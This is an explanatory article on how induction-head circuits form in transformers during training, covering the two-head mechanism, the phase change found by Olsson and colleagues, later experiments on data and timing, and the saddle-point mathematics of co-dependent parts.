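# How induction heads form: mutually dependent circuit parts that appear together in training

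## The induction circuit and the puzzle of how training builds it

An induction circuit is a pair of components inside a transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models. It lets the network continue a sequence that has already occurred in its input. If a text contains the name "Dursley" and the first fragment of that name appears again later, the circuit raises the probability of the rest. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic first described the circuit in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). They analyzed small transformers with one and two layers and found the circuit only in those with two. Each component seems to be useless without the other, so it is puzzling that training produces both.

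### Prediction, loss and gradient descent

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each position, it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) call the transformer the standard architecture for building large language models.

Training uses a number called the loss to measure how bad the model's predictions are. If the model gave probability $p$ to the token that came next, the loss at that position is $-\log p$. This is about 0.7 when $p$ is one half, about 4.6 when $p$ is one in a hundred, and zero when $p$ is 1. The overall loss is an average over a vast number of positions, so a mechanism that helps only with repeated names lowers it little if names rarely repeat.

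The model's behaviour depends on its weights, a long list of numbers $\theta$ that start out small and random (the initialisation). Gradient descent improves them step by step. At each step it computes the gradient $\nabla L(\theta)$, which holds one slope per weight: how fast the loss $L$ would change if that weight alone moved a little. It then shifts every weight a short way downhill,

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \, \nabla L(\theta_t),$$

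where $\eta$ sets the step size. For a small step the loss falls by roughly $\eta \, \lVert \nabla L \rVert^2$. Each slope takes all the other weights as they currently stand. A change that would pay off only after some second change elsewhere gets no credit for that future payoff, and a weight whose slope is zero stays where it is.

### Attention heads and the residual stream

A transformer keeps a running vector, called the residual stream, for each position in the text. The vector starts as a numerical code for the token at that position. Each layer reads the vector and adds the result of its computation to it. Elhage and colleagues treat the stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself. Whatever one layer adds remains available to later layers unless one of them removes it. The vector has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones, while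 a single attention head often works with only 64 or 128. The vector can therefore hold several pieces of information without mixing them.

Attention heads move information from one position to another. We write $x_i$ for the residual stream at position $i$. Each head has four weight matrices.

1. It computes a query $q_i = W_Q x_i$ at the current position, and a key $k_j = W_K x_j$ at the current position and each earlier one.
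2. It scores each position $j$ by the dot product $q_i \cdot k_j$, which is large when query and key line up. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights $A_{ij}$ that sum to one.
3. It computes a value $v_j = W_V x_j$ at each of those positions, averages the values using the weights $A_{ij}$, and adds $W_O \sum_j A_{ij} v_j$ to the residual stream at position $i$.

Queries and keys determine which positions the head reads from, while values and the output matrix $W_O$ determine what information it moves. The two tasks use separate weights, so a head can do one well and the other badly. Ordinary transformers also have MLP layers, which transform each position's vector separately, but the small models in which researchers understand the induction circuit best have none.

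### The circuit at work on one short sequence

The circuit's rule is usually written [A][B] … [A] → [B], meaning that if token B followed token A earlier in the text, the circuit predicts B when A appears again. For example, in the text "Mr Dursley and Mrs D", the tokeniser (the program that cuts text into tokens) has split the surname into "D", "urs" and "ley". The model has to predict what follows the second "D", at position 7.

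| Position | Token | Mark that the first head writes | Match with the query from position 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mr | none | no |
| 2 | D | "after Mr" | no |
| 3 | urs | "after D" | yes |
| 4 | ley | "after urs" | no |
| 5 | and | "after ley" | no |
| 6 | Mrs | "after and" | no |
| 7 | D | "after Mrs" | no |

The first head, in the first layer, is a previous-token head. Its query at position 3 matches the key at position 2 only because position 2 comes just before. The value at position 2 carries the identity of the token there, "D", and the head's output matrix writes that identity into the residual stream at position 3. The vector at position 3 now encodes both its own token, "urs", and the previous token, "D", in separate parts. The head does the same at every other position after the first, and most of the information it writes goes unused.

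The second head, the induction head, sits in a later layer and works in two steps. In the match step, its query at position 7 encodes the current token, "D", and its keys encode the marks. Only position 3 carries the mark "after D", so nearly all of the attention goes there. In the copy step, the head copies the identity of the token at position 3, "urs", into the residual stream at position 7 in a form that raises the probability of "urs" as the next token. Once "urs" is at position 8, the head matches the mark "after urs" at position 4 and predicts "ley". The circuit can reproduce a long passage this way, one token at a time. If the current token has not appeared before, the heads that Elhage and colleagues studied attend to a special token at the start of the text and contribute nothing.

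The induction head attends to the token after the earlier "D", and never needs to attend to the earlier "D" itself. Descriptions are sometimes imprecise about this, and the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes it both ways. The detail matters because only the mark, and nothing in the token "urs" itself, identifies position 3 as the right place to read from.

A line of algebra makes the dependence explicit. Let $t_j$ be the code for the token at position $j$, and let $M = W_O W_V$ be the first head's combined value and output matrices. After the first layer, the stream at position $j$ is roughly $t_j + M t_{j-1}$. Ignoring the mark at the current position, the second head's score for position $j$ is then

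$$t_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K \, t_j \; + \; t_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K \, M \, t_{j-1},$$

with $W_Q$ and $W_K$ belonging to the second head. The first term compares the current token with the candidate token, which any single head can do. The second compares the current token with the one before the candidate, and this is the term that does induction. Elhage and colleagues call the arrangement K-composition, because one head's output feeds into another head's keys. The second term is a product of weights from both heads. Set $M$ to zero and it vanishes; leave $M$ in place but scramble $W_Q^\top W_K$ and the marks sit in the stream unread.

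There is good evidence that real heads in small models work this way. Elhage and colleagues fed a two-layer model a sequence of tokens drawn at random from its vocabulary and repeated three times. The induction heads still attended to the right positions, even though knowledge of English could not help. The weights of those heads also had the form expected from the algebra: both the match step and the copy step mapped tokens to themselves.

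Real circuits are somewhat messier than the diagram. The previous-token head in that model also gave some attention to the current token and to the one two places back. After publication, the team found a bug that had hidden some connections between heads. Two of the induction heads also read from another first-layer head, which attends to the last several tokens. Models that store position codes in the residual stream can also use a second algorithm for the same task.

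*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) strips the circuit down for theoretical study, using a simplified two-layer transformer trained to recall which label had followed a given item. Three numbers in the model's weights describe the finished circuit. One makes each label attend to the item before it, one makes the final item attend to the label that carries a matching mark, and one sends that label to the output. The circuit therefore has two heads but three functions, which matters when working out which parts depend on which others.

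### Why one attention layer is not enough

A single head scores a candidate position using only what the residual stream holds there and at the current position. In the first layer, position 3 holds "urs" and a code for its place in the text, but no information about the "D" before it. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) gives this as the reason induction needs two heads in different layers.

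One-layer models learn a cruder substitute for the induction circuit. In the one that Elhage and colleagues examined, 10 of 12 heads mostly copied: they attended to an earlier token and raised its probability of coming next when it could plausibly follow the current one. Because this method relies on statistics stored in the weights about which tokens tend to follow which, it fails on new names and random tokens, which the induction circuit can handle.

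Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) proved this limitation in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*. If a one-layer transformer with $h$ heads, $m$ dimensions and $p$ bits of numerical precision solves the task on every input of length $n$, then $hmp$ must grow at least in proportion to $n$. A two-layer transformer can solve it with a fixed number of heads and dimensions, and with precision that grows only like $\log n$.

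The proof uses two people, Alice and Bob. Alice holds $k$ bits, and Bob wants one of them, but Alice does not know which. If she can send only one message, it must contain at least $k$ bits. Alice's bits go at every second position of a sequence. Bob fills the slots between them with zeros, except for a question mark just before the bit he wants, and the sequence ends with another question mark. A transformer that solves the induction task outputs Bob's bit. In a single layer, Alice's tokens affect the result only through a weighted average and its normalising factor, and she can compute her share of both without knowing Bob's tokens. She could therefore send Bob those few numbers for each head, about $hmp$ bits in all, and he could finish the calculation. Since the message needs at least $k$ bits, $hmp$ must be at least of order $k$. The argument fails for two layers, because by the second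 layer each of Alice's positions can contain information from Bob's token before it, so she can no longer compute her share alone.

The theorem's bound does not exclude a one-layer solution for a layer with 12 heads, 768 dimensions and 16-bit numbers, because the product of these is about 147,000, well above a context of a few thousand tokens. Training results are more informative. Olsson and colleagues never saw induction heads form in one-layer models, and Sanford and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which one-layer transformers were hard to train on the task while two-layer ones learned it.

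### The puzzle

Neel Nanda, who had worked on the original Anthropic research, described the difficulty in 2022. The two heads together lower the loss a good deal, but each helps only if the other is present, and at the start of training neither is. Naively, no gradient should push towards either head, so gradient descent should never discover the circuit. By the same reasoning, networks should learn only things that resemble a linear regression, where each weight helps a little by itself. The problem is harder still because each head needs both its reading weights and its writing weights in order before the circuit works. Yet Olsson and colleagues found that induction heads form in language models of every size they trained with more than one layer, and within a short stretch of training. Nanda suggested several explanations, including that the random initial weights already contain useful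 fragments.

The naive argument conflates three claims that can be true or false separately: each part is useless alone, the gradient towards each part is exactly zero, and gradient descent must therefore find both parts by luck.

If each finished part is useless without the other, adding a perfect previous-token head to a network with no induction head should not improve the loss, and neither should adding a perfect induction head to a network with no previous-token head. Whether that holds depends on the training data. In a string of random tokens with one repeated stretch, the preceding token doesn't help predict the next one, so the previous-token head's marks can help only a head that matches on them. English is less random, so the marks may be useful without such a head. The copy step might also be useful on its own, since one-layer models do a lot of copying without matching on a preceding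 token.

The gradient at initialisation measures how the loss responds to tiny changes in individual weights, none of which installs a whole head. A part of the circuit that is useless without the other would have a zero gradient if the untrained network contained nothing at all in place of the missing part. But an untrained network has small random weights there, so anyone who infers a zero gradient from uselessness has to say what "absent" means for such weights.

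Even a slope of exactly zero at the start would support the appeal to luck only if the slope stayed at zero throughout training as the weights changed. But training changes the weights for many reasons unrelated to induction, such as learning which words are common.

These distinctions matter beyond one small circuit because the same argument applies to any mechanism with co-dependent parts, which lower the loss only or mainly when the others are present. One example that worries people in AI safety is an inner planner, a part of a trained network that pursues a goal by predicting and comparing the consequences of its options. It would need to represent options, predict where they lead and rank the results, and it is not obvious that any of these abilities would lower the loss without the rest. In small models, researchers can lay out the induction circuit weight by weight and watch it form,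 which nobody can yet do for an inner planner. If the naive argument were sound, it would show that gradient descent cannot assemble such a planner, but it would also show that gradient descent cannot assemble an induction circuit.

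## The sudden appearance of induction heads in language models

Research on how induction heads form began when Chris Olah, a researcher at Anthropic, noticed a bump in the loss curve of a two-layer model he was training. Olsson and colleagues then examined 34 transformers to find out what happens during the bump. They saved snapshots of each model during training and looked for changes in its predictions and attention heads.

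### The models and the scores

The team studied four groups of models. Two groups were small models with one to six layers, one with only attention layers and the other with MLP layers too. The third group was six larger models, ranging from 4 layers and 13 million weights to 40 layers and 13 billion weights. The fourth had a modified attention mechanism that makes induction possible in a single layer. The team trained each small model on about 10 billion tokens and kept 200 snapshots of it. They had only 14 or 15 snapshots of each large model, so the timing for those models is much less precise.

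In-context learning means predicting better by using information in the current input, without any change to the weights. Olsson and colleagues scored it by comparing the average loss at two positions in a text:

$$\text{score} = L_{500} - L_{50}.$$

A model that makes good use of context has a lower loss at the 500th token than at the 50th, so its score is negative. If the gap is 0.4, the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at the later position. The choice of 50 and 500 was arbitrary, but other choices gave similar results. The score reflects everything that makes late tokens easier to predict, rather than a particular skill such as working out a task from a few examples.

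The team identified induction heads by their behaviour because the weights of large models are hard to interpret. They generated 25 random tokens, repeated the sequence four times and gave it to the model. A head's prefix-matching score measures the match step. It is the average share of the head's attention that goes to tokens that followed earlier occurrences of the current token. A second score measures the copy step by how much the head's output favours the token it attends to. Because the tokens are random, a high score on both tests is good evidence of induction.

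### What changed between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens

Early in training, the loss at token 500 was less than 0.15 below the loss at token 50. Between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, the gap grew to about 0.4 and stayed there for the rest of training. In the small models, where the snapshots are close together, the change happened between about 1 and 3 billion tokens. In the large models, it took up perhaps 1 or 2 percent of training.

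Induction heads formed in the same window, with the prefix-matching scores of some heads rising abruptly. The bump in the loss curve also occurred then, as the loss briefly dropped visibly faster than it did just before or after. Such a bump is unusual because the curve averages over so many tokens that most new abilities don't visibly change it. The team also tracked each model's loss on 10,000 individual tokens, and the overall pattern of these losses changed direction sharply during this window.

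The changes in individual predictions looked like the effect of induction heads. On the opening of the first Harry Potter book, the models became much better at finishing "The Dursleys", which occurs several times. They became worse at the first "Mrs Potter" because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before, which would lead an induction head to predict "Dursley" again.

One-layer models formed no induction heads, their loss curves had no bump, and they gained little in-context learning. This comparison helps rule out the training schedule as the cause. The learning rate (the step size $\eta$) was still rising for the first 1.5 billion tokens, which overlaps with the window in the small models, but the one-layer models had the same schedule and no bump. Almost all the models saw the same text in the same order, so a peculiarity of that text could have lined up their timing. But the change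 appeared again when the team trained small models on a different dataset of only books.

### The smeared-key experiment

One-layer and two-layer models differ in many ways, and the ability to form an induction circuit is only one of them. Olsson and colleagues therefore changed the attention mechanism to supply what a one-layer model lacks. In a "smeared key" head, the key at position $j$ is a mixture of the ordinary key there and the key of the position before:

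$$\tilde{k}_j = \sigma(\alpha)\, k_j + \bigl(1 - \sigma(\alpha)\bigr)\, k_{j-1}.$$

Here $\alpha$ is a single number for each head, which training adjusts along with the other weights, and $\sigma$ squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1. The first token has no predecessor, so its key stays as it was. The head's score for position $j$ becomes

$$q_i \cdot \tilde{k}_j = \sigma(\alpha)\, q_i \cdot k_j + \bigl(1 - \sigma(\alpha)\bigr)\, q_i \cdot k_{j-1}.$$

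The second term makes the comparison that requires a previous-token head in an ordinary transformer. In the "Dursley" example, the key at position 3 now contains part of the key for "D", even without another head. The values are not mixed, so a head that attends to position 3 still copies "urs".

The team trained one-layer and two-layer models with smeared keys, and ordinary models of the same sizes for comparison. The one-layer model with smeared keys went through the phase change, while the ordinary one did not. The two-layer model with smeared keys went through it earlier than the ordinary two-layer model.

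This was the most direct early test of whether the parts of the circuit depend on each other during training. Removing a head from a finished model can show that the circuit needs it at the end, but not much about what delayed the circuit's formation. When the model was given the previous token's information directly, induction heads formed without a previous-token head, and sooner, as expected if they are normally slow to form because they have to wait for that head.

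The experiment tests the dependence in only one direction, since nobody supplied a ready-made induction head to see whether a previous-token head would form faster. Smeared keys also give every head abilities beyond induction, such as recognising a pair of adjacent tokens, and these could explain some of the improvement. Later "clamping" experiments intervene more precisely by holding single steps of the circuit fixed.

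The one-layer model still changed abruptly even though it didn't need a previous-token head, so the delay in forming one can't be the only reason for the abruptness. A smeared-key head still has to learn both to match and to copy, and either ability is of little use for induction without the other.

### Which evidence is causal

Olsson and colleagues regarded their ablations, rather than the smeared-key experiment's intervention on training, as their strongest evidence. They removed attention heads one at a time from small models and remeasured the in-context learning score, more than 50,000 times in all. In the small attention-only models, almost all in-context learning came from induction heads, from the start of the phase change to the end of training.

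The main version of this test kept every head's attention pattern as it was before the removal. A previous-token head contributes to induction by shaping the later head's attention pattern, so this version leaves most of its contribution in place. The test therefore measures how much the model relies on what induction heads copy, not how much those heads need the previous-token head.

The computation needed to remove every head at every snapshot grows faster than the size of the model, and the team did not do it for the large models. They took this into account when grading their evidence. The small models here have one to six layers, and the large models are the series from 13 million to 13 billion weights.

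| Claim | Small, attention only | Small, with MLP layers | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads contribute to in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| Induction heads account for most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

For the large models, the main evidence is that induction heads and in-context learning appear together. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because each model has only 15 snapshots, spaced ever further apart. The team also raised the possibility that the phase change is the point at which a model first learns to combine heads in different layers. Induction heads would then be one of several results of that change, and the others might also contribute to in-context learning.

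A replication published with the paper gives better evidence on how much the circuit relies on both heads. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reported that his group had replaced individual heads' attention patterns with idealised ones in two-layer attention-only models. They compared the resulting change in loss with the increase from removing the head entirely. For the previous-token head, a pattern that attended only to the previous token recovered 99 percent of the head's contribution. For the induction head, exact matching on one token recovered about 65 percent, and matching on two tokens in a row raised this to about 75 percent. The simple description of the circuit therefore accounts for nearly all of what the previous-token head contributes and most of what the induction head does.

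### Predicting when induction heads form

A window of 2.5 to 5 billion tokens might seem to be a property of transformers, but it depends on how the model is trained. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, varied the batch size $B$, which is the number of text sequences behind each update of the weights, and the context length $C$, which is the number of tokens in each sequence. They took the point where the best prefix-matching score in the model starts to climb as the moment of emergence. Across 35 models, including six from the public Pythia family, the number of updates before that point was close to

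$$U = \frac{e^{13.26}}{B^{0.37}\, C^{0.62}}.$$

Each update uses $BC$ tokens, so the number of training tokens at emergence is

$$N = e^{13.26}\, B^{0.63}\, C^{0.38}.$$

Doubling the batch size cuts the number of updates by about 23 percent but raises the number of tokens by about 55 percent. With 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens per update, the formula gives about 2,800 updates, or 46 million tokens. With Pythia's 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, it gives about 390 updates and 820 million tokens. The correlation between predicted and observed token counts was 0.986. Model size, which ranged from 50 million to 7 billion weights, made no detectable difference.

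The formula's prediction is too low for the original Anthropic models. With about 128 sequences of 8,192 tokens per update, it predicts roughly 370 million tokens, but Olsson and colleagues observed 1 to 3 billion in small models. The context length is outside the range used to fit the formula. The learning rate warmup may also matter, since it lasted 1.5 billion tokens in the Anthropic runs and only about 10 million in the models that Aoyama and colleagues trained themselves. The direction of the two effects is safer to trust than the constant.

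The most useful result for the puzzle of co-dependent parts may be how little the timing varied between random seeds. Aoyama and colleagues trained models with six combinations of batch size and context length, using three seeds for each. Within a combination, the standard deviation of the emergence point was between about 2 and 16 percent. If gradient descent found both heads by luck, one would expect some runs to find them early and others very late. Three seeds is a small sample, but the consistency suggests that something pushes the weights towards the circuit at a fairly predictable rate.

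### How much repetition the data must contain

The data determine whether there is any such push. Aoyama and colleagues described repetition in a text with two numbers. Frequency is the share of tokens that have already appeared in the context. Reliability is the share of those repeats that are followed by the same token as before. In the sequence A B C D E F A B E F, four of the ten tokens are repeats, so the frequency is 0.4. Two of those four, the second A and the second E, are followed by the same token as the first time, so the reliability is 0.5.

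They then trained 60 two-layer models on artificial text that kept the word-pair statistics of real English but had a chosen frequency and reliability. Induction heads formed in some models and failed to form in others, with a fairly clear boundary between them:

$$\text{reliability} = 0.156 \times \text{frequency}^{-0.378}.$$

The boundary lies at a reliability of about 0.2 when the frequency is 0.5, and at about 0.37 when the frequency is 0.1. Reliability mattered more than twice as much as frequency. Induction heads formed at a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.5, but not with the two values swapped, even though the text contained just as many repeated pairs. A possible reason is that, as in the "Mrs Potter" error, copying a token's earlier successor makes the prediction worse whenever a different token follows. At a reliability of 0.1, this happens in nine repeats out of ten.

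Repetition alone was not enough either. In a further experiment on fully synthetic data, the team removed the ordinary statistical link between each token and the next. No model developed a strong prefix-matching head, even when frequency and reliability were both 0.9, although other measures showed partial copying.

### No special burst of data

A sudden change in a model might have a sudden cause, such as a batch of unusually repetitive documents. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, looked for one by estimating how much each training sample contributed to the formation of a given head. For a sample $z$ their estimate has the form

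$$I(z) = -\nabla f^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z),$$

where $f$ measures how strongly the head copies the right token on repeated random sequences, $L(z)$ is the loss on the sample, and $H$ describes the curvature of the loss. The calculation covers only the head's own weights. A large positive value means that giving the sample more weight in training should strengthen the head.

This kind of estimate assumes that the model is near a minimum of its loss, which is doubtful in the middle of training. The retraining experiments are therefore more convincing than the estimates. Chen and colleagues took four Pythia models with 14 to 160 million weights and reran the part of training in which induction heads form. Cancelling the updates from the most influential samples, at most 10 percent of the total, made the heads form later or more weakly, while repeating those samples made them form sooner. Doing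 the same with randomly chosen samples had almost no effect.

Many of the influential samples were highly repetitive: XML files, LaTeX source, database rows, and even a meaningless string of letters repeated many times. They were spread evenly across the part of training the team analysed, with no cluster just before the heads appeared. A sample's original position in training did not matter either. When the team replaced the influential samples from steps 1,400 to 1,500 with influential ones from earlier or later in training, these also worked better than random replacements. Induction scores still rose noticeably when the team cancelled the updates from 95 percent of samples.

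So the change is sudden even though the data that drive it arrive steadily. Chen and colleagues describe this as steady accumulation up to a critical threshold. That description fits their results, but it does not explain what accumulates in the weights or why the last stage is so fast. Their estimates cannot answer these questions because they omit a sample's indirect effect on the induction head, which comes from strengthening the previous-token head. Because the two heads depend on each other, this indirect effect could be a large share of the total.

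### What remains when copying does not pay

If the circuit forms because copying lowers the loss, removing that benefit should prevent the phase change. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested this with a training method called HAPAX, named after the linguists' term for a word that occurs only once in a text. The model reads ordinary text, but a token does not count towards the loss if it completes a pair already seen in the context. In the "Dursley" example, the second "urs" would not count, because "D" and "urs" have already appeared together. The rule excluded 31.7 percent of the tokens in their data from the loss.

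They trained two models with a billion weights each, one normally and one with HAPAX. By the end, the HAPAX model's accuracy at repeating random sequences was 66 percent lower than the normal model's. A control run showed that the choice of excluded tokens mattered, not just the number. After 5,000 steps, accuracy was 93.7 percent with normal training, 13.3 percent with HAPAX, and 93.5 percent when as many tokens were excluded as in HAPAX but chosen at random. The normal model developed 12 heads with prefix-matching scores above 80 percent, and they appeared suddenly. The HAPAX model had one, which developed gradually over 1,800 steps.

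The intervention shows that the abrupt change depends on the reward for copying, and it separates copying from other kinds of in-context learning. Şahin and colleagues gave both models 34 tasks whose answers do not have to come from the prompt, such as naming the capital of Egypt after seeing other countries paired with their capitals. Average accuracy was 20.6 percent for the normal model and 19.5 percent for the HAPAX model. Some prompts happened to include the right answer among their examples, so a model could score by copying it. When those prompts were excluded, the HAPAX model did better, scoring 22.1 percent against 15.1. The two models acquired these abilities at about the same point in training. Accuracy was low on many of the tasks, and the main comparison rests on one training run of each model, though a larger pair with 2.8 billion weights showed similar trends.

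Şahin and colleagues recalculated the earlier in-context learning score, the difference between tokens 50 and 500, using only tokens that copying could not predict. The sudden improvement in the normal model disappeared. The jump that Olsson and colleagues measured was therefore mostly a jump in copying, which weakens their suggestion that induction heads account for most in-context learning in large models. Chen and colleagues found that the same score rose and fell with induction heads in their retraining experiments, but this too may largely reflect copying. The score is still useful for identifying when the induction circuit starts to improve predictions.

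In a smaller experiment with the normal model, Şahin and colleagues took the output of an early layer after 5,000 training steps, when that layer already contained previous-token heads, and inserted it into the same network with its original random weights. The highest prefix-matching score among the untrained later heads rose from 0.076 to 0.122. The three heads that then scored highest were also among the five strongest prefix-matching heads at the end of training. The layer's output contains more than previous-token marks, and 0.122 is far below the score of a working induction head. Still, some heads seem to start with a slight tendency to match, which has a visible effect only once an earlier layer supplies something to match on.

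## Why mutually dependent parts produce a plateau and then a sharp drop

If repetitive text arrives at a steady rate, something in the network must turn steady input into sudden improvement. A model with only a few numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose a mechanism has $k$ parts, and part $i$ has a strength $a_i$ that is 0 when the part is absent and 1 when it works perfectly. If the parts depend on each other completely, the mechanism performs only as well as the product of their strengths, and a simple loss is

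$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\bigl(1 - a_1 a_2 \cdots a_k\bigr)^2 .$$

The loss is one half if any part is missing and zero if all are at full strength. The induction circuit has roughly this form because the score in its match step contains a product of weights from both heads, and the copy step multiplies the result.

### The slope for one part contains all the others

Differentiating the loss with respect to one strength gives

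$$-\frac{\partial L}{\partial a_i} = \Bigl(1 - \prod_j a_j\Bigr) \prod_{j \neq i} a_j .$$

The first factor is the improvement still available, and the second is the product of all the other strengths. Under gradient flow, which is gradient descent with extremely small steps, each strength grows at this rate. A mechanism with a single part has no second factor, so it learns fastest at the start. With two parts, each grows in proportion to the other's strength, and if both strengths are exactly zero, neither changes.

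The point where both strengths are zero is a saddle point. The gradient there is zero, but raising both strengths to 0.1 lowers the loss from 0.500 to 0.490, while raising one and making the other negative increases it. The argument that gradient descent can never find mutually dependent parts holds only at this exact point, and training starts slightly away from it. With two parts at 0.01, each slope is about 0.01, and with three it is about 0.0001. Even with slopes this small, gradient descent strengthens the parts, and the slopes get steeper as the parts grow.

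If all parts start equal they stay equal, and each follows

$$\frac{da}{dt} = a^{k-1}\,\bigl(1 - a^k\bigr).$$

The table gives the time for every part to grow from 0.01 to 0.9. One unit of time is $1/\eta$ training steps, where $\eta$ is the step size.

| Number of parts | Total time | Time until the loss has fallen by a tenth | Remaining time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 | 0.05 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 5.3 | 3.1 | 2.2 |
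| 3 | 100 | 97 | 2.2 |
| 4 | 5,000 | 4,998 | 2.0 |

Adding parts makes the plateau much longer but hardly changes the length of the drop. On a plot of the whole run, a drop lasting two units therefore looks gradual with one part and sudden with four.

The parts grow throughout the plateau. With three parts, each strength is close to $1/(100 - t)$ for most of the run. Each part takes 50 time units to grow from 0.01 to 0.02 and another 25 to reach 0.04. After 90 units each part is at 0.1, but the product of the three is only 0.001, so the loss has barely changed. Before induction heads appear, a model may similarly be accumulating partial versions of each part that are too weak in combination to affect its predictions.

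### How the delay depends on the starting strength

While the parts are weak, the growth rate is approximately $a^{k-1}$. The time needed to get from a small starting strength $\varepsilon$ to some fixed threshold $\vartheta$ is then

$$t \approx \begin{cases} \vartheta - \varepsilon & k = 1 \\ \log(\vartheta/\varepsilon) & k = 2 \\ \dfrac{\varepsilon^{-(k-2)} - \vartheta^{-(k-2)}}{k-2} & k \geq 3. \end{cases}$$

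With two mutually dependent parts, halving the starting strength lengthens the delay before the drop by only 0.7 time units. With three parts, it doubles the delay, and with four, it quadruples it. Severe delays therefore begin at three parts.

Some of the increase in the table arises because every part starts at 0.01, so each added part makes the starting product smaller. If the starting product is 0.0001 in every case, the total times for two, three and four parts are 5.3, 21 and 50, so the delay still grows, but far less than in the table.

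The mathematics is older than the study of induction heads. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, analysed deep linear networks, which multiply their input by several weight matrices in a row with no nonlinear step between them. Such a network can compute only what a single matrix could, yet it learns in a very different way. For two matrices, they split the task into separate modes, each pairing a pattern in the inputs with a pattern in the outputs. Let $s$ be the strength of the correlation between the two patterns, and let $a$ and $b$ be the strengths with which the two matrices carry the mode. Then

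$$\frac{da}{dt} = b\,(s - ab), \qquad \frac{db}{dt} = a\,(s - ab).$$

With $a = b$, the product $u = ab$ follows

$$u(t) = \frac{s\,e^{2st}}{e^{2st} - 1 + s/u_0},$$

where $u_0$ is its starting value. If $u_0$ is small, the term $s/u_0$ keeps the fraction near zero until the exponential catches up. The result is an S-curve: a long flat stretch, a steep rise and a levelling off. The delay is proportional to $1/s$, so the network learns strong correlations first.

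This solution is exact only for special starting weights that keep the modes from interfering. In simulations, it was also a good approximation for linear networks with small random weights and for a nonlinear network on the same task, though Saxe and colleagues warned that how well it fits nonlinear networks probably depends on the problem. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks* (2021) gives the same pattern of escape times for linear networks of any depth: they are logarithmic for two layers and follow a power law for more than two.

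Rawal and DeWeese (2026), in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, proved the rule for networks with smooth nonlinear layers. They also corrected it for networks in which the first $r$ layers start at a small scale $\varepsilon$ and the others start at ordinary size. In these networks, $r$ replaces $k$, and the total depth affects only a constant factor. They set that constant using one run for each $r$, then predicted the delay for other starting scales, including in runs on images of handwritten digits and small photographs. The proof covers only the first escape from the saddle in fully connected networks with a squared loss, and it does not cover attention.

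### Starting strength in a real network

A transformer has no single weight that measures the strength of a previous-token head, so the nearest equivalent at the start of training is the overlap between the random initial weights and the direction the finished head needs. In a space of $n$ dimensions, a random vector typically has about $1/\sqrt{n}$ of its length along any chosen direction, which is a tenth for a vector with 100 entries and about half a percent for a weight matrix with 64 rows and 768 columns. The overlap is small but almost certainly not exactly zero. Şahin and colleagues may have observed this overlap when they found that some untrained heads already had a slight tendency to match.

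The overlap can also have the wrong sign. With two parts this does little harm, because $a^2 - b^2$ stays constant under gradient flow. The stronger part therefore keeps its sign, and its effect on the gradient pushes the weaker part through zero. The pair converges to the saddle only if the parts have exactly equal magnitudes and opposite signs.

For a given product of starting strengths, the plateau is close to its longest when the two parts start equally strong. Nam, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, call the mutual scaling of growth rates the dynamical feedback principle. They describe how this effect weakens when one factor starts much larger than the other. The large factor hardly changes, and the small one learns almost as if it were alone. In the two-part model, starting strengths of 0.1 and 0.001 have the same product as two strengths of 0.01, but the loss falls by a tenth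 after 1.5 time units rather than 3.1. A network that had already built one part for another purpose would also have a shorter plateau.

How often the mechanism is useful also affects when it appears. Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, trained a two-layer nonlinear network on five tasks that appeared with different frequencies. In each task, the network had to report whether three particular bits among 32 contained an odd or even number of ones. They modelled each task as a product of two numbers that grows at a rate proportional to the task's frequency, and calibrated one constant on a network that learned a single task. The resulting S-curves predicted when the network trained on all five tasks would learn each one. This is encouraging for such a crude model, but the calibrated constant includes the difficulty of discovering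 which bits matter, which the model does not explain.

### When the parts are vectors and matrices

Real parts have many components, most of them initially irrelevant. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, built on a toy model by Jermyn and Shlegeris (2022) that includes this complication. The target is a matrix of rank one, meaning that its entries are products $a_i b_j$ of the entries of two fixed vectors. Two learned vectors, $\tilde a$ and $\tilde b$, have to reproduce it. Under gradient flow with a squared loss,

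$$\frac{d\tilde a}{dt} = a\,(b \cdot \tilde b) - \tilde a\,\lVert \tilde b \rVert^2 ,$$

and the equation for $\tilde b$ has the same form. The first term adds to $\tilde a$ a component along its target, in proportion to how well $\tilde b$ already matches $b$. The second shrinks $\tilde a$ in every direction.

Random vectors in 100 dimensions are nearly perpendicular to their targets, so training mostly shrinks them at first. The loss falls quickly as the irrelevant components disappear, then flattens because the correct components are still tiny. Once the correct components are large enough to reinforce each other, the loss falls again in an S-curve. The early fall does not come from building the mechanism, so the loss can drop well before the plateau without any part being close to finished.

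The plateau depends on the rank of the target. A sum of several rank-one matrices has a higher rank, and the learner needs several pairs of vectors to fit it. With vectors of length 100, a target of rank 10 gave an even longer plateau than rank one, but at the full rank of 100 the plateau vanished and the loss declined smoothly. At full rank, the random vectors together already cover nearly all the directions in the target, so every component has a useful gradient from the start. The pairs also finish forming at different times, so their many small drops add up to a gradual decline in the total loss, even though the two vectors in each pair still depend on each other.

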